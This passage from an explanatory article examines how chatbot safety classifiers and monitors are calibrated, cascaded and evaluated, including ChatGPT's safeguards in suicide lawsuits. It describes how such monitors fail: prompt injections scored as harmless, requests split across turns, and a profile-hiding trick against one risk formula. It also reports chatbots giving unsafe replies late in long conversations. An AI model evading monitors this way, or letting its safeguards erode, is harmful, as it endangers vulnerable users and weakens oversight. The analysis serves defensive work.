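A low calibration error is weak evidence of safety when risky messages are rare. In the example at the start, 1,000 of a million messages were risky. A classifier that gave every message a score of zero would miss all 1,000 and still have a calibration error of only 0.1%.

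*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) proves the general point and gives a real example. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 detects prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in text that an AI system processes, such as an email. On a test with 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, its overall calibration error was 0.062, which looks respectable. On the attacks alone the error was 0.907, so the classifier gave them an average attack probability of only about 9%.

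The second figure is useful for designing a cascade because it shows whether attacks get middling scores that would trigger escalation. It does not measure calibration in the usual sense, since even a perfectly calibrated classifier would do badly on it if it could not tell attacks from harmless text. In Biswas's tests, three detectors gave the attacks they missed an average probability of at least 99% of being harmless. Like GuardChain's confident errors, these attacks would never reach a second stage.

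### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling adjusts a classifier's probabilities after training. A developer takes a set of labelled examples and finds the number T that makes the probabilities fit the labels best when it divides the logits:

p(unsafe) = σ(z / T), where z = z_unsafe − z_safe.

The name comes from sampling temperature, which uses the same arithmetic, but T is a fixed correction to the score and doesn't affect what the model writes. An operator can therefore use a sampling temperature of zero and a T of 1.6 in the same system. With z = 4, this T lowers the score from 98.2% to about 92%.

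Scaling never changes the order of the scores or moves one across 50%. When Lan and colleagues tested the larger version of Prompt Guard 2, it missed 39,119 attacks at a threshold of 50%. Scaling raised the average score of these attacks from 1% to 29%, but the classifier still missed all of them at that threshold.

A developer who chooses thresholds by testing them on labelled data gains nothing from scaling, because the unscaled scores allow the same decisions at different thresholds. Scaling helps when the developer calculates the thresholds from costs, as in the example above.

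Temperature scaling can even make escalation less accurate if the rule for escalating stays the same. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) escalated texts from a small version of Llama Guard 3 to a larger one whenever the small model's uncertainty passed a fixed cutoff. The average F1 score for picking out the texts that only the larger model got right was 0.35 without temperature scaling and 0.17 with it, probably because softer scores pushed many more texts over the cutoff.

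The small model's uncertainty was a poor indicator of which texts to escalate. On one data set, perfect routing would have escalated only 5.1% of texts and outperformed either model alone, but calibrating the small model cannot show which texts the larger one would classify correctly. Lee and colleagues trained a separate router to select texts for escalation, much like the one in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, and it reached an F1 of 0.50.

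### Guard models in 2024 and 2026

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad study of how well guard models' confidence matches their accuracy. It tested nine of these models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, on 12 benchmarks. Average calibration error ranged from 14% to 29% on users' prompts and from 11% to 28% on chatbots' replies. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence.

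On jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%. Liu and colleagues treat the calibration error as a reason to doubt its reliability. But an F1 that high means WildGuard misclassified at most 13% of the prompts, so much of the calibration error must have come from correct verdicts with low confidence. A cascade would escalate those prompts, which costs money but doesn't by itself cause harmful ones to be missed.

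Temperature scaling, with T fitted on one small benchmark and applied to the rest, helped only a little. The original Llama Guard's error on prompts fell from 28.5% to 26.3%, while the error of another model, MD-Judge, rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

These models are now old, but newer ones trained in the same way are not clearly better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of old and new models on the same seven data sets.

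| Model | Calibration error on prompts, Liu and colleagues | Calibration error on prompts and replies, Lek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 9.5% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 10.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | – | 12.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | – | 13.8% |
| LLaDA-Guard | – | 8.8% |

Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard did better in the later study only because the data differed, so the figures in the two columns can't be compared. In the later study, Llama Guard 4 did worse than Llama Guard 3.

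LLaDA-Guard, which Lek's team built, had the lowest error. Most guards predict a label from the text, and can do so from one suspicious phrase. LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text and compares how well it can reconstruct them assuming the text is safe versus assuming it is unsafe, so the whole text contributes to the score. On average, its error was only slightly lower than Llama Guard 3's, and it still reached 16% on one data set.

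Since 2024, many classifiers have begun to reason before they answer. Chegini and colleagues found that this raised accuracy but made the scores less useful. Their safety-trained version of Llama 3 8B caught 40.0% of unsafe texts at a 1% false-positive rate without reasoning, and 13.8% with it. Reasoning pushed scores towards 0 or 1 even when the verdict was wrong. In one example, the classifier's probability that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% at the start of the reasoning to 99% at the end. A first stage that has to pick out uncertain cases should therefore probably score the text without reasoning.

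### ProbGuard: estimating how a reply will end

Labelled data normally marks a text only as safe or unsafe, so nobody can check directly whether a particular score of 25% is right. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by estimating the chance that a chatbot's reply will turn out unsafe, given its first few tokens. Researchers can check that estimate by sampling replies that begin with those tokens.

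To get reference probabilities, the team stopped a reply after 5 to 20 tokens and had the chatbot continue it 16 times at a temperature of 1, for up to 512 tokens each. A classifier called CalibEval judged every completed reply. If it judged 4 of the 16 unsafe, the reference probability was 25%. ProbGuard then learned to predict this number in one pass from the user's prompt and the probabilities of the chatbot's 50 most likely tokens at each step.

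Sixteen samples give a rough estimate. It typically differed from the 128-sample estimate by about 7 percentage points, and 3.6% of replies fell on the other side of the threshold. More samples would have reduced this noise, but not any mistakes that CalibEval makes consistently. On one data set, CalibEval missed 5.6% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe ones.

ProbGuard's calibration error for replies from the model Qwen3-8B on that data set was 2.5%, against 9.8% for the best of 13 other methods. Across all tests, its average error was 72% lower than the best alternative's. The comparison favours ProbGuard because it was trained on reference probabilities made in the same way, while guards such as Llama Guard 3 were trained to classify the text they are given, not to forecast the rest of it.

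Jailbreaks are a more practical test. After ten tokens, ProbGuard cut the average success rate of six attacks on Qwen3-8B from about 46% to 0.75%, compared with 2.4% for Llama Guard 3. These tests used only harmful requests, so they don't measure how many harmless replies ProbGuard would stop.

The method does not work for users at risk, because a developer can have a chatbot finish the same reply 16 times but can observe a person's next week only once. For the man with the lease and the savings account, the uncertainty is about what he already intends, and only clinicians' labels or known outcomes could show whether a score of 25% is right.

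### A second stage that flagged almost everything

Lan and colleagues at eBay tested how well a cheap detector can decide which texts need a second check for prompt injection. The detector was one of two versions of Prompt Guard 2 or Jev, a commercial model trained to return calibrated probabilities. Texts with uncertain results went to GPT-5.5, which stated the probability of an attack. The team fixed all settings using separate data before the main test on 47,611 texts, 88% of which were attacks.

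The team wanted GPT-5.5 to miss as few attacks as possible. On 1,000 calibration examples, they chose a threshold of 0.0527, at which it missed no attacks but flagged 98.6% of the harmless texts. The threshold is an odd number because the team had applied temperature scaling to GPT-5.5's stated probabilities, with a T of 1.591. Before scaling, it corresponds to a probability of almost exactly 1%. GPT-5.5 had presumably given at least one attack a probability of only 1%, so the threshold had to be that low to catch it. Nearly all the harmless texts must have scored at least as high.

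If a rule allows no misses, the threshold depends on the most misleading attack. GPT-5.5 could distinguish attacks from harmless texts far better than the 98.6% suggests. At a threshold of 50%, it missed 17% of attacks in the main test and wrongly flagged 13% of harmless texts. Accepting a few misses on the calibration examples would probably have prevented many false alarms.

A second stage with such a threshold is nearly useless. In the worked example, stage one escalated 49,950 safe messages. A second stage with a false-positive rate of 98.6% would flag about 49,250 of them, so even if it caught every risky message, it would raise PPV only from 1.9% to 2.0%. The cascade would cost six times as much as stage one alone.

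To miss no more than 1% of attacks in the main test, the whole system had to escalate at least 91.9% of texts, and it then blocked 41% to 46% of the harmless ones. This was partly because the first stage classified many of the attacks it missed as harmless with high confidence. Calibrated probabilities did not solve this, since Jev had to escalate as many texts as Prompt Guard 2.

The mix of texts also makes the cascade look worse than it might in live use. With the illustrative costs given earlier, the three cascades cost 1.35 to 1.39 per text. Blocking every text without checking any would have cost 0.12, because only 12% were harmless. Attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, so blocking everything would mostly block harmless texts, and a first stage could correctly clear many more texts.

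A second stage is worth having only if, at the threshold it will use, it clears most of the harmless messages that reach it and still flags most of the risky ones. The developer should measure this on messages the first stage has escalated.

The first stage's score may also fail to pick the right messages to escalate. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) describes a fact-checking cascade that matched the accuracy of its expensive second stage at a third of the cost, but escalating the same share of claims at random did just as well. An operator can check for this at little expense by running the same comparison on stored messages.

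### When a plain verdict is better

A plain verdict is often better than a probability when the last stage reasons before it answers. That stage has no later stage to escalate to, its scores cluster near 0 and 1, and reasoning tends to make its verdicts more accurate. Reasoning is not always worth the time, though. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, built a guard without reasoning that judged chatbots' replies slightly better than a larger reasoning guard and about 150 times faster.

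Using the verdict is also safer when the only available score is a confidence the model states in words and the team has too few labelled examples to test it. A threshold of 0.7 on such a score may be arbitrary, even though it looks precise. Clinicians can more easily review and correct clear written criteria for "unsafe" than a numerical threshold.

Some messages should trigger a crisis response whatever the score. If a user writes that they have just taken an overdose, the system should respond at once, and in the same way whether the score is 0.88 or 0.97.

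## ChatGPT's safeguards in long conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the company's classifiers flagged hundreds of messages without any effective response. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death, but it has described weaknesses in its safeguards that checking single messages could not fix.

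### What OpenAI said in August 2025

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* on August 26, 2025, the day the Raines filed their suit. The statement described several layers of protection. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to withhold instructions for self-harm, respond with empathy, and direct suicidal users to professional help, such as the 988 hotline in the US. Classifiers also checked ChatGPT's replies, and the system blocked those that broke the rules, with stricter protections for minors and logged-out users.

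OpenAI said that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline number when someone first mentioned suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented. OpenAI also said that the classifiers let through some content they should have blocked, usually because they underestimated its severity, and that it was adjusting their thresholds.

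A classifier that scores one message at a time does not become less reliable in a long conversation, because its input does not grow with the conversation. That is a good reason to run one beside the chatbot. But the classifier does not receive anything the user wrote earlier, and the chatbot, which does, may still respond badly to it.

The statement also shows how much depended on the chatbot's own replies. When OpenAI detected a user planning to hurt someone else, a small team reviewed the conversation and could refer an imminent threat to the police. The company described no such review for users who might hurt themselves, and it did not refer these cases to the police, to protect the users' privacy.

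### The allegations in Raine v. OpenAI

In their *First Amended Complaint*, Matthew and Maria Raine allege that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image in their son's conversations. According to them,

- the software flagged 377 messages for self-harm,
- 181 of these scored above 50%, and 23 scored above 90%,
- the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025,
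- the last photograph he sent, which showed preparations for his death, scored 0%.

The Raines also allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with their son, although ChatGPT routinely refused requests for copyrighted text. They say the chatbot's memory feature had recorded his age.

If these figures are right, 196 of the 377 flagged messages scored 50% or less, so the threshold for flagging text was already fairly low. Lowering it further would mainly have added to the flags that had no effect.

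According to the complaint, his use of ChatGPT also rose, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. Flags and total use would both have risen roughly tenfold, so the share of messages flagged may hardly have changed. If a "chat" means a message, 20 flags a week would be about 1% of his messages in April. A system that tracked the average risk per message could have missed the change, while a weekly count of flags would have shown it.

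The Raines also allege that OpenAI tested GPT-4o, the model their son used, almost entirely on single prompts before releasing it. They infer this from OpenAI's own figures. On requests for self-harm instructions, the model scored 100% in single-prompt tests and 73.5% in tests that were conversations with several turns. The two sets may have differed in difficulty as well as length, so the gap cannot be attributed to length alone. It does show that a perfect score on single prompts is weak evidence of how a model handles conversations.

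In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that a full reading of the chats shows the chatbot did not cause his death (Claims Journal, 2025). OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. The company argued that his "misuse" of ChatGPT contributed to the harm (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*).

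The two sides' numbers can both be right. If they are, the system repeatedly detected the risk but kept giving a response that was not working. Readers cannot tell from either number whether a different response would have saved him.

The Raines' suit is still at an early stage. It is part of a proceeding in which a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). In November 2026 Hindustan Times still listed the Raines' suit among those OpenAI faces, and there have been no reports of a trial or a ruling on the facts. The number of suits has grown. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) analyses eight new complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs.

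### Three ways a safeguard can fail

The allegations describe three failures that need different remedies.

| Failure | Alleged example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The system does not detect the risk | The last photograph scored 0% | A better classifier, or one whose input includes earlier messages |
| The system detects signs of risk but does not add them up | Flags rose to over 20 a week and nothing changed | A record of risk that carries over between messages and conversations |
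| The system detects the risk but does not respond effectively | 23 messages scored above 90%, and no conversation stopped | A stronger response, such as alerting someone who can help |

OpenAI's plan to adjust thresholds addresses only part of the first failure. A lower threshold can catch a message that scores 40% but not one that scores 0%, as with GuardChain's confident misses. A classifier might well give a photograph a low score by itself, but a much higher one when it follows months of messages about suicide.

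If a system does not combine flags across a conversation, the three-hundredth flag has the same effect as the first. Any method of combining them, such as a count or a running average, needs rules for how long old flags should matter.

Better detection doesn't help when a user has already disclosed the risk. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at 29. She had told ChatGPT that she was having suicidal thoughts, and it urged her to seek professional support, suggested a safety plan and gave her the 988 number. Her parents, best friend and therapist did not know she was suicidal. Her mother believes the chatbot kept Sophie from confiding in people. Nobody can test that, but her case shows that a correct referral may change nothing if the user doesn't act on it.

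It is harder to say what an effective response would have been. The Raines fault OpenAI for never ending a conversation, but ending one could leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to. Alerting a relative or a crisis worker brings in someone who can act, but it intrudes on the user's privacy and makes false alarms much more serious.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Parents who use them get a safety notification if the system detects signs of serious trouble in their teenager's chats. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a similar feature that would let adults name a trusted contact to receive notifications. These changes address the lack of an effective response by alerting another person to the risk.

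But an alert is sent only if the detector flags the conversation and someone has already set up the feature. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports on a newer suit, over a death in April 2026. The parents allege that their son asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life and that they received no warning in the 23 days before he died. These allegations are also untested.

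By October 2025, OpenAI was also routing sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. A false alarm does little harm because the user still gets an answer from a different model, so routing is a sensible use of an uncertain score.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who compared 630 responses in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesired answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI also estimates that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail in them. The clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of responses, so a score near 100% would partly reflect whose judgement OpenAI had adopted.

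In May 2026, OpenAI introduced the change most relevant to rechecking, "safety summaries" (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). These are short factual notes about signs of danger in earlier conversations, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them in later conversations only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to recognise when earlier messages in the same conversation change the meaning of a later request.

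In OpenAI's tests on difficult cases, safe responses improved by the following amounts:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Long single conversations | 50% | 16% |
| Across conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI does not give the rates before or after the change, so these percentages do not show how often the system still fails. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90%, or from 20% to 30%.

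OpenAI also rated the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary could lead ChatGPT to treat a user as suicidal because of something they never wrote, or to miss the detail that makes a later request alarming. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries.

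Safety summaries could help with someone like the man with the lease and the savings account if he asked for each thing in a separate chat. But there would be a summary only if the system had recognised a warning sign in an earlier chat. If each of his chats looked ordinary, there might be no summary.

Independent tests also show progress. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 variants of AI models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still had trouble with less clear requests, such as creative writing about suicide. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that most models were too willing to help with farewell notes even when the user's distress should have been apparent. The card for the man's sister is one such request.

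Earlier tests by the company Mpathic had similar results. The tests consisted of 300 role plays about suicide, designed by clinicians and each 10 to 15 turns long. The six leading models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the risk was subtle or developed over a long conversation, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

### What a 1% false-positive rate means at this scale

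In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Of the 900 million weekly users it reported in February 2026, 0.15% is 1.35 million people.

Suppose a classifier judges each user once a week, with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

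- Users correctly flagged: 1,350,000 × 0.95 ≈ 1.28 million
- Users wrongly flagged: 898,650,000 × 0.01 ≈ 8.99 million
- PPV: 1.28 / (1.28 + 8.99) ≈ 12%

About seven out of eight flagged users would show no such signs. If a person spent one minute on each alert, the reviews would take about 171,000 hours a week, or the work of about 4,300 full-time staff. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.14%.

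Repeated checks make false alarms harder to avoid. If the 1% false-alarm rate applied to each message and the errors were independent, a user who sent 50 harmless messages in a week would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice, the errors would cluster among certain users, such as novelists or nurses, so fewer people would be affected, but some would be flagged repeatedly.

Such a classifier could still serve as a first stage, narrowing the pool from 900 million users to about 10 million, or trigger a mild response such as routing to another model. It would be a terrible basis for calling the police or alerting a parent.

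The 0.15% estimate is uncertain. If the detector wrongly flagged just 0.1% of users, and OpenAI did not correct for this, about two-thirds of the 0.15% would be false alarms. But the figure covers only explicit signs, so it leaves out people who show only indirect signs.

### DistressBench and the 35% figure

In October 2026, Scale AI published *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well chatbots act on a crisis they have recognised. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, the clinicians also decided on a list of things a good reply should do and weighted them by importance. Three language models then judged the replies of 25 chatbots by majority vote. On a sample of 75 conversations, these judges agreed with the clinicians at least as well as the clinicians agreed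 with one another.

The median chatbot met 71.4% of the weighted criteria, and the best, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4%. The chatbots were best at avoiding harm and worst at taking action:

| What the reply should do | Median chatbot | Best chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give resources the user can act on | 70.3% | 86.6% |
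| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |

The study found that in 35.3% of the conversations in which a chatbot fully recognised the crisis, its final reply left out at least one resource or safety step that the clinicians had asked for. A reply could give a hotline number and still count as a failure if it left out another step. The most widely reported version of this result is that chatbots recognised the crisis but gave no referral in about 35% of conversations, which is not what the study found. UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help* gives roughly this version.

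Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these incomplete cases to find out how often help was missing altogether. In 18%, the final reply offered no route to human help, and in 5.5%, no reply in the conversation did. If the sample is representative, about 6% of all recognised crises ended with a reply that offered no route to help, and about 2% had no such route in any reply. Both rates are much lower than a 35% failure to refer, though 2% would still be a lot of people on a service the size of ChatGPT.

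In a follow-up experiment on 22 of the models, Rein and colleagues paired replies that had failed a criterion with replies that met it. For 85% of the failed criteria, by weight, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion when shown the criterion, but did not prefer that reply otherwise. This suggests that a separate classifier could help by adding a helpline number to the screen whatever the chatbot writes. It would not help with de-escalation, which depends on the reply itself.

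One of the tested services shows how a filter can do harm. It returned no reply in 7.5% of conversations, including 34.2% of those in which the user grew more agitated but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A test that checked only for harmful output would have counted every missing reply as a success.

DistressBench provides less evidence about long conversations. The chatbots scored 68.5% in conversations with several turns and 74.2% in single exchanges, but nearly all the longer conversations had only three user messages, and they may have been harder for reasons other than length. Rein and colleagues tried to measure where in a conversation the replies got worse, but gave up because agreement between the clinicians' labels for individual turns was barely better than chance. Anyone training a classifier to find the exact turn at which a conversation goes wrong may have the same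 difficulty.

In a separate set of 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, testers tried to make a small Gemini model fail and succeeded in 18. This shows that such failures are possible, but not how often they occur in ordinary use.

### What the law requires of detection

Two US state laws require chatbot operators to have a protocol for users in crisis, according to *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026). California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. Operators must have a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, including a notice that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. They must also publish details of the protocol and use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation.

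New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, addresses detection more directly. It requires a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm that users express, again including a referral to a crisis service.

Neither law sets a minimum sensitivity or a maximum false-positive rate, or explicitly requires an operator to evaluate a whole conversation. Both depend on what the user expresses, so a classifier that checks one message at a time and shows a hotline number could plausibly satisfy the detection requirement.

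From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. If an operator referred one teenager more than 100 times, each referral would count toward that total.

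## Tracking risk that builds up over many messages

A system can react to a rise in flags like the one the Raines allege only if it keeps some record of risk from one message to the next. It can rerun a classifier on the whole conversation after each message, or score each message once and combine the scores. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) proposes a more elaborate method that tracks three trends across a conversation.

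### When every turn passes but the conversation is unsafe

Mishra and colleagues call the problem conversational risk accumulation (CRA). A conversation shows it if

- the conversation as a whole breaks a safety policy,
- every turn scores below the threshold of a classifier that sees only that turn,
- a scorer that also uses the earlier turns would reach its own threshold.

For example, a user might split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions, keep pressing a chatbot until it stops refusing, or collect enough facts about a stranger to find them. The framework is aimed at people who want something harmful from the chatbot, not people in crisis.

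Whether a conversation shows CRA depends on the classifier. A weak classifier may pass every turn of a conversation while a better one flags at least one turn, so the same conversation would show CRA in one system but not in the other. The third condition excludes very little because it only requires that a suitable scorer exist, and somebody could devise one for any unsafe conversation.

### The three monitors

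The first monitor measures semantic drift, or how far the conversation has moved from its starting point. An embedding model turns the user's opening request into a list of numbers, e₀, and a summary of the conversation at turn t into another, eₜ. The drift is

S₁ = 1 − cos(e₀, eₜ).

The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Drift is 1 minus the cosine, so a cosine of 0.6 gives a drift of 0.4. Drift measures a change of subject, not harm. The man who asked about a lease, a dog and a savings account would probably score high, but so would someone who asked about flights and then about dinner.

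The second monitor tracks accumulated information. Software picks out the people, organisations and places in the chatbot's replies and records what the chatbot has disclosed about each. Every disclosed attribute has a weight, from 0.05 for public facts to 0.35 for restricted ones. The score is

S₂ = Σ (w × a²) / Σ w_max,

where w is the total weight disclosed about one entity, a is the share of its attributes disclosed, w_max is the weight if the chatbot disclosed everything, and the sums run over all entities. Squaring a makes the last details count most. Suppose a person has four attributes with weights of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.35, and the chatbot reveals them in that order. The score is 0.05 after two disclosures, 0.28 after three and 1 after four.

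This score can fall even while each turn discloses something new, because every new entity enlarges the denominator in the formula as written. Mishra and colleagues state that it cannot. If the chatbot followed the third disclosure with one public fact about a second person, the score would drop from 0.28 to 0.14. An attacker could therefore hide a nearly complete profile by asking about other people as well.

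The third monitor looks for growing compliance. It marks each reply 1 if it contains a refusal or a hedge and 0 if it does not, then fits a straight line through the last six marks:

S₃ = −(slope of the line).

Three refusals followed by three compliant replies give a slope of −0.26, so S₃ is 0.26. A chatbot that complies from the start has a slope of zero, so the monitor misses it. The software also recognises refusals by keywords. In a check on 200 samples, its labels matched Llama Guard 3's only 11.5% of the time.

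The simplest version of the framework adds the three signals with fixed weights:

CRA = 0.35 × S₁/2 + 0.45 × S₂ + 0.20 × σ(κ × S₃),

where σ is the function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and κ sets how steeply it rises. If κ is 5, the examples above combine to 0.35 after the third disclosure and 0.68 after the fourth. The default level for a warning is 0.45, so only the last disclosure would trigger one.

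Mishra and colleagues also trained a small neural network, CRA-Net, to combine the signals with five other features of each turn, such as the length of the reply. They trained a variant, CRA-Net DA, with a penalty for revealing the type of attack, which pushes it towards features that attack types share.

### Results on CRA-Bench

The CRA-Bench benchmark pairs 600 risky synthetic conversations with 600 harmless ones on matching topics. Every conversation has eight user turns, so a classifier cannot succeed by counting messages. The first version reused a small set of sentence templates. For the second version, GPT-4o-mini wrote eight paraphrases of each template to show which methods had memorised the wording.

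The table gives results on the 240 test conversations. AUC again measures how well a method ranks risky conversations above harmless ones, and random guessing scores 0.5. The last column uses thresholds meant to catch 90% of risky conversations.

| Method | AUC, original | AUC, paraphrased | Harmless twins flagged, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest drift at any turn | 0.553 | 0.616 | 70.8% |
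| Weighted sum of the three monitors | 0.598 | 0.569 | 72.5% |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.829 | 42.5% |
| CRA-Net DA | 0.919 | 0.919 | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the whole transcript | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% |

The weighted sum was barely better than guessing, partly because many of the harmless twin conversations were about historical figures such as Marie Curie. The names and places in them raised the second monitor's score more than the risky conversations did. CRA-Net did far better, but much of its advantage disappeared when the wording changed.

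The study used only drift in its turn-level baselines and did not run an ordinary safety classifier on the individual messages. It therefore did not test whether the risky conversations meet the second condition of its definition, and the comparison does not show that turn-level classifiers miss them.

Reading the whole transcript worked best. On a larger version of the benchmark with five types of attack, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard both had an AUC above 0.99 without training on it. Computing CRA-Net's inputs takes 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn conversation, and Llama Guard 3 read the whole transcript in 84. Mishra and colleagues argue that CRA-Net needs less compute, but their figure of 0.2 milliseconds per conversation leaves out the time to compute those inputs.

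Mishra and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of attack in the training data. When CRA-Net DA was trained on four attack types and tested on the fifth, its AUC averaged 0.647. When the type left out was split-up requests, its AUC was 0.259, much worse than guessing. They have not tested the framework on logs from a real company's product.

The recommended threshold for CRA-Net DA needs more checking. At 0.492, the model reportedly caught every risky test conversation and flagged none of 1,000 harmless public chats. At 0.476, it reportedly caught 90% of the risky conversations and flagged all of the harmless chats. Raising the threshold can't make a model catch more conversations, so the two detection rates can't both describe the same model on the same conversations. Even if the result at 0.492 is right, a shift of 0.016 in the scores could make the model flag every harmless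 chat.

### Why the CoSafe result was misleading

The weighted sum had an AUC of 0.9999 on CoSafe, an existing set of 1,800 conversations. But all 750 gradual attacks in the set have three user messages and all 1,050 comparison conversations have one, so just counting the messages gives a perfect score.

Mishra and colleagues found this problem themselves and repeated the test with 132 harmless chats that also had three user messages. The AUC fell to 0.083, so the drift monitor nearly always scored the harmless chats as riskier than the attacks. People change the subject more in ordinary chats, and the monitor treats that as a warning sign.

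CRA-Net DA ranked the same attacks much better, with an AUC of 0.929 against 222 harmless chats of equal length. But the attacks and the harmless chats came from different collections, so differences in style may explain part of this result. Plain CRA-Net ranked the attacks almost as well, with an AUC of 0.919, but it caught only 21% of them at the threshold chosen on CRA-Bench.

### Simpler ways to carry risk forward

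An operator who already has a classifier can carry risk forward in several simpler ways.

- Rescore the whole transcript after each message. The classifier can connect details from any point, but the input keeps growing.
- Rescore only a recent window, such as the last ten messages. The cost stays bounded, but earlier evidence disappears.
- Keep the highest score so far. One alarming message counts for the rest of the conversation, but weak signs never add up.
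- Keep a moving average, such as half the new score plus half the previous average. This is the kind of smoothing that Anthropic's probe applies to tokens.
- Keep a cumulative sum of how far each score exceeds a normal level.

The cumulative sum, often called CUSUM, is a standard tool for detecting a change in a stream of measurements. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) traces such methods to work by Page in 1954 and describes the goal as limiting false alarms while keeping the delay before detection short. With a normal level of 0.2, the rule is

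S = max(0, previous S + score − 0.2),

with an alarm when S reaches 0.5. The maximum with zero prevents a long harmless stretch from building up credit that would hide later risk. The table applies three of the rules to six messages that become slightly more worrying.

| Turn | Score | Highest so far | Moving average | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
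| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

No message comes near the per-turn threshold of 0.5, but the cumulative sum passes 0.5 at turn six. The moving average would never reach 0.5, however long the conversation continued at 0.35. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, proves more generally that a weighted average cannot exceed the highest single score.

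A cumulative sum can raise false alarms and can miss a single high-scoring message. A harmless conversation about a sad novel that scores 0.25 at every turn would set off the alarm at turn ten, so the normal level has to suit the kind of conversation. A single message at 0.6 would raise the sum only to 0.4, too low to set off the alarm, which is a reason to keep the per-turn threshold as well.

The scores also have to come from separate messages. If the classifier rescores the whole transcript each time, one worrying message could keep the score at 0.35 for the rest of the conversation. The sum would reach 0.60 after four checks, even if the user wrote nothing else worrying. And if each message scores close to zero by itself, as with the man's lease and his dog, the sum does not grow.

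*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a cumulative sum to detect jailbreaks that unfold over several turns. It converts each turn's risk score to a logit, subtracts the average logit of harmless conversations and adds the result to the sum. If the sum enters a range just below the alarm level, a small model simulates the next three turns with hostile and with harmless messages. A large gap between the two outcomes triggers an early alarm.

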